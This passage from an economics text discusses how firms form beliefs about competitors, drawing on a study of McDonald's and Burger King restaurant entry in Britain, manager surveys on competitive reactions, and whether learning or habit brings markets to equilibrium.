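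Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan needed a weaker assumption in their study of where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in Britain between 1991 and 1995. McDonald's took Burger King's existing restaurants into account, but Burger King paid almost no attention to those of McDonald's. This is odd because the two chains compete for the same customers. Burger King might have been drawn to places that were attractive in ways the data don't show, gained from customers that McDonald's brought to the area, or misjudged what McDonald's would do next.

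The study allows for all three explanations and separates them with a version of the rival-only cost change. The number of restaurants McDonald's had in a district last year affects its cost of expanding there, but doesn't affect Burger King's profit once this year's number is taken into account. Last year's number should therefore influence Burger King only by changing what it expects McDonald's to do. The test rejects the hypothesis that Burger King's beliefs were correct, but doesn't reject the same hypothesis for McDonald's. Burger King mostly underestimated how likely McDonald's was to open a second restaurant in a district where it already had one. With correct beliefs, Burger King would have earned almost 3% more in 1991, but practically nothing more by 1995.

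Entry mistakes may last longer than pricing mistakes. A firm can revise a price next month, but it can't easily move a restaurant or a telephone network, so it gets fewer chances to learn from its entry decisions. Estimates of how well firms predict entry are therefore a poor guide to how well they predict prices.

### What managers say they consider

Researchers can ask managers about their reasoning instead of inferring it from their decisions. *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports three studies. In the first, business students interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price (57 managers) or developed a new product (44). The students asked what the main considerations had been, and what questions the managers would ask if they faced a similar decision now. The students didn't mention competitors, and didn't know that the study was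 about competitors.

In the second study, 47 executives in a management programme were playing Markstrat, a simulation in which teams run competing companies and rivals' decisions affect each team's results. They listed the factors they would consider before cutting a price, raising an advertising budget or choosing a market for a new product.

The table shows the percentage of managers who mentioned each factor in a pricing decision. The last three rows add up to the row above them because each manager who mentioned competitors is counted in only one of those three.

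| Factor mentioned | Past price change | Similar decision now | Price cut in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own costs, targets or capacity | 83% | 73% | 94% |
| Customers | 53% | 53% | 98% |
| Competitors | 74% | 62% | 95% |
| – only what they had done or were doing | 58% | 33% | 55% |
| – what they would do next, but not how they would react | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| – how they would react to the decision | 5% | 18% | 17% |

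Managers mentioned reactions even less often for other decisions. Only 2% did so for a past new product, and none did for advertising in the simulation.

The 5% figure represents about three managers, and students chose whom to interview, so it can't be a precise estimate for firms in general. Managers may also leave out things they routinely consider. But they readily mentioned competitors' past and current behavior, so they hadn't forgotten about the competition.

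A firm that sets its price once, without seeing its rival's, needs to predict what the rival will charge, not how it will react. The share of managers who mentioned rivals' future behavior, including reactions, was 16% for past price changes, 29% for a similar decision now and 40% in the simulation. In all three cases, then, most managers did not report making the forecast that theory starts from, let alone considering what rivals thought of them.

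In the third study, Montgomery and colleagues showed the combined results to 96 other managers, including 30 specialists in competitive intelligence or marketing research, and asked for explanations. On average, the managers rated the results 7.3 out of 10 for plausibility. About 90% said that internal factors matter more, though this partly repeats the ranking they had just seen. About 81% cited company culture, such as a focus on short-term returns or the need to justify decisions to colleagues, and 58% said that uncertainty about competitors can't be resolved. Only about 12% said that information was hard to get, and a similar share said that it was hard to analyse. Just 2% said that competitors had little effect on each other.

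Montgomery and colleagues conclude that managers neglect rivals' reactions mainly because they see little benefit in predicting them, rather than because prediction takes too much effort. These reasons overlap when uncertainty about a rival can't be resolved, because trying to resolve it is then both difficult and pointless.

None of the three studies asked managers for probabilities, and few surveys of firms do. Aguirregabiria and Jeon give the example of a German survey that asks whether a firm expects its production to increase, stay about the same or decrease. An Italian survey does ask for probabilities, but about future demand. Firms may also have reason to hide what they expect of competitors. Experimenters deal with this by paying people more for more accurate forecasts, but a firm that stands to lose business by revealing its beliefs would require a very large payment. Aguirregabiria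 and Jeon knew of no study that had tried this with firms.

Surveys have measured higher-order beliefs about inflation. In 2021 Olivier Coibion and colleagues published a survey of firms in New Zealand that asked managers what inflation they expected and what they thought other managers expected. Managers can therefore answer questions about each other's beliefs. But inflation is the same for every firm and statisticians publish it, whereas a rival's cost is private. A survey about pricing would have to ask managers about a named rival's cost and next price, and about how that rival's managers would answer the same questions about the respondent's firm.

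### Reaching equilibrium without thinking about rivals

Economists can reply that none of this matters if firms arrive at equilibrium prices anyway. A manager who looks only at competitors' current prices behaves much like the firms in the running example that started at 6, responded to each other's last price and soon charged about 4. Wrong forecasts cost each firm only 0.28 in the first round and 0.02 in the second, out of profits of about 34, so managers who see little benefit in forecasting are right about a market like this.

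Managers who ignore their rivals' reactions may even push prices towards the one-shot equilibrium. If both firms charge 6, a manager who expects the rival to retaliate may keep that price, as in Friedman's repeated game, while one who ignores retaliation will cut it to 4.5. The survey results are therefore a bigger problem for theories of tacit collusion than for the equilibrium price of 4.

The British electricity market supports this reply, since its firms reached an equilibrium through experience. But they made the same decision every month, saw all their rivals' bids and faced stable demand. Without such conditions, learning may be slow or go wrong. Small electricity firms in Texas were still far from their best responses after the market opened, although they were improving. Firms also can't learn from reactions they don't notice. In a simulation by Clark and Montgomery, which Montgomery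 and colleagues also cite, managers failed to notice 79% of their competitors' reactions and did worse as a result.

Habit is less reliable than learning, because a rule that gives the right price today may be wrong after costs change. Suppose both firms have zero costs and have learned to charge 4, and their managers now think of this as "cost plus 4". If both costs rise to 3, the equilibrium price is 6, but the rule gives 7. The equilibrium model would have fitted the old prices perfectly but failed to predict the new ones. This is a serious limitation in merger cases, where economists need to predict prices after a change.

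If a market has several equilibria, the way firms learn can also determine which one they reach. *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that discusses the British study, makes this point about policy changes. One firm's early choice can change how its rival responds, and therefore which equilibrium the market reaches. An economist who knows only that firms will eventually reach some equilibrium can't predict what buyers will pay.
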